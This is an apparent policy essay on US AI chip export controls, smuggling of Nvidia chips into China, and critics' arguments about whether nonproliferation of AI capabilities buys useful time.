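Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates, one based on chips missing from legal supply chains and the other on chips for sale on China's gray market. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

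Trade records suggest that the flow is large. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they go next, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear only in the Chinese figures. Some are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a typical price for AI hardware.

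Export controls can make a big difference even if they leak. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that without chip exports the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. If Nvidia could sell China unlimited numbers of its H200 chip, that advantage could shrink to 1.2 times. If the leader's AI ability grows about 7.5-fold a year, the larger advantage would amount to a lead of 18 to 23 months and the smaller one to a lead of about a month. This calculation overestimates China's present lag, so the true difference is probably smaller, but the calculation would have to be far off for the controls to be pointless.

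AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) judged that US export controls had badly hurt China's chipmaking but had not seriously slowed its AI models. The US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China had reportedly imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips legally the year before. Chinese labs still matched American ones on many tests. The chip shortage may have hurt their ability to serve customers more than the quality of their models. DeepSeek, for example, had to limit access after releasing R1.

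The first reports since the new rule suggest a stronger effect. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report that Nanos and colleagues cite. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. One source blamed the delay of the next flagship model from Zhipu (Z.AI), which had been planned for November, partly on American labs' defenses against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

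A longer gap between releases lengthens the average lag. Suppose each of Moonshot's models is two months behind the American frontier on the day it comes out. Moonshot is then five months behind on average if it releases a model every six months, and eight months behind if it releases one every 12 months. China as a whole would lose less ground if other labs released models in between.

These forecasts come from people with an interest in making the rule look harmful, and the companies will adapt. Zhipu has already released a smaller model that it claims can match models three or four times its size. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The release dates of the next Chinese flagship models will be better evidence than any forecast.

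Over a longer period, controls may help China's own chip industry by giving it customers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic companies will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Asia Society's *America’s Technology Siege Is Working* argues, however, that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, and that the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse ones at a critical time. China's leading chipmaker reportedly gets about a third as many working chips from its advanced process as TSMC does.

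Asia Society is probably right about the next few years. A company can have a large market share and still supply few chips, and Chinese companies would not rent and smuggle so many American chips if domestic ones were good enough. Chatham House's doubts will carry more weight if Chinese factories solve their production problems.

### What the critics of nonproliferation object to

Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and that governments would need ever stricter rules to maintain the delay. Because open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones, a government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from everyone would have to restrict the release of open weights, then access to the best closed models, and perhaps also what researchers may publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, these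 restrictions could all fail at once, before society had prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who favors such rules to state in advance where they would stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about hackers and bioterrorists, but a government that only wants to stay ahead of China can let old abilities spread and protect the newest. They call chip controls a modest intervention. Still, those controls have grown, from chips in 2022 to rented computing in 2026, as people found ways around each round. The growth is not automatic, since Washington has loosened the controls at times.

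Toner also doubts that restrictions can last, and compares the problem to controlling uranium if each new bomb design needed less of it. Inspectors could start by watching a few large plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Her alternative is to use the adaptation buffer well. This is the time between when people can see a dangerous ability coming and when it becomes widely available. Governments can lengthen it by predicting the ability earlier or delaying its wide release. Suppose experts can predict an ability three months before the first model has it, and open-weight models have it eight months after that. Society then has 11 months to prepare. Delaying the open release by two months would make it 13. Predicting the ability two months earlier would have the same effect without restricting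 anyone. During the buffer, Toner wants governments to help power and water companies improve their security, pay for vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment.

She warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast. She also says that her argument does not apply to policies aimed at the frontier, or to AI systems that escape human control. Her argument is therefore not an objection to efforts to keep American models ahead of Chinese ones.

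Horowitz and Kahn do write about states. They reject the comparison with nuclear weapons for three reasons:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important political use of splitting the atom is the bomb.
- AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them and Chinese companies may learn to make them.
- Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

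They are right that controls cannot hold AI back permanently, but AI differs less from nuclear technology than they suggest. Uranium ore turned out to be common, so states could control mainly the equipment for enriching it. Kemp counts 14 countries that built centrifuges with modest resources. Far fewer companies can make advanced AI chips. But Nvidia sells millions of these chips around the world for ordinary business, which makes them harder to control.

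If the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, that also helps the case for controls in one respect, because a policy that keeps a rival six months behind still achieves something after the rival has AI. A policy of keeping a rival from getting the bomb, by contrast, fails on the day of the rival's first test. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but consider the idea unproven.

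### When a few months are worth buying

These critics all accept that a few months may have some value. Toner approves of keeping frontier models private until open ones catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access might help in the short run. Horowitz and Kahn write that export controls gain time, and that the important question is how to use it.

A short delay is most useful for work that can be done piece by piece. Each browser that Mozilla repaired and each bank that replaced its encryption was safer at once, so every extra month helped. Other projects are worth little until they are nearly complete. If a missile defense takes five years to build, three extra months of secrecy make almost no difference unless they are the months needed to finish it.

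A lasting lead over a rival state is more useful than a one-time delay. If chip controls keep China six months behind year after year, the United States will have the better systems whenever a crisis comes. Keeping one discovery secret for six months helps only if the crisis comes within those months. Even a lasting six-month lead would not be enough if turning better systems into a decisive advantage takes two years, but a government may still want the lead, as it wants better aircraft.

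The policy's downsides also have to be small. Keeping a model from the public for a few months costs its maker some sales, and the maker can end the delay at any time. A secured national project would take years to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is hard to justify for the same few months unless they are likely to be decisive. Chip controls fall in between because they may eventually strengthen China's chip industry.

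Finally, the people who need the time a lead provides have to be able to use it. The cyber defense agency CISA had no access to Mythos Preview for at least the first two weeks of a lead that lasted only about five months.
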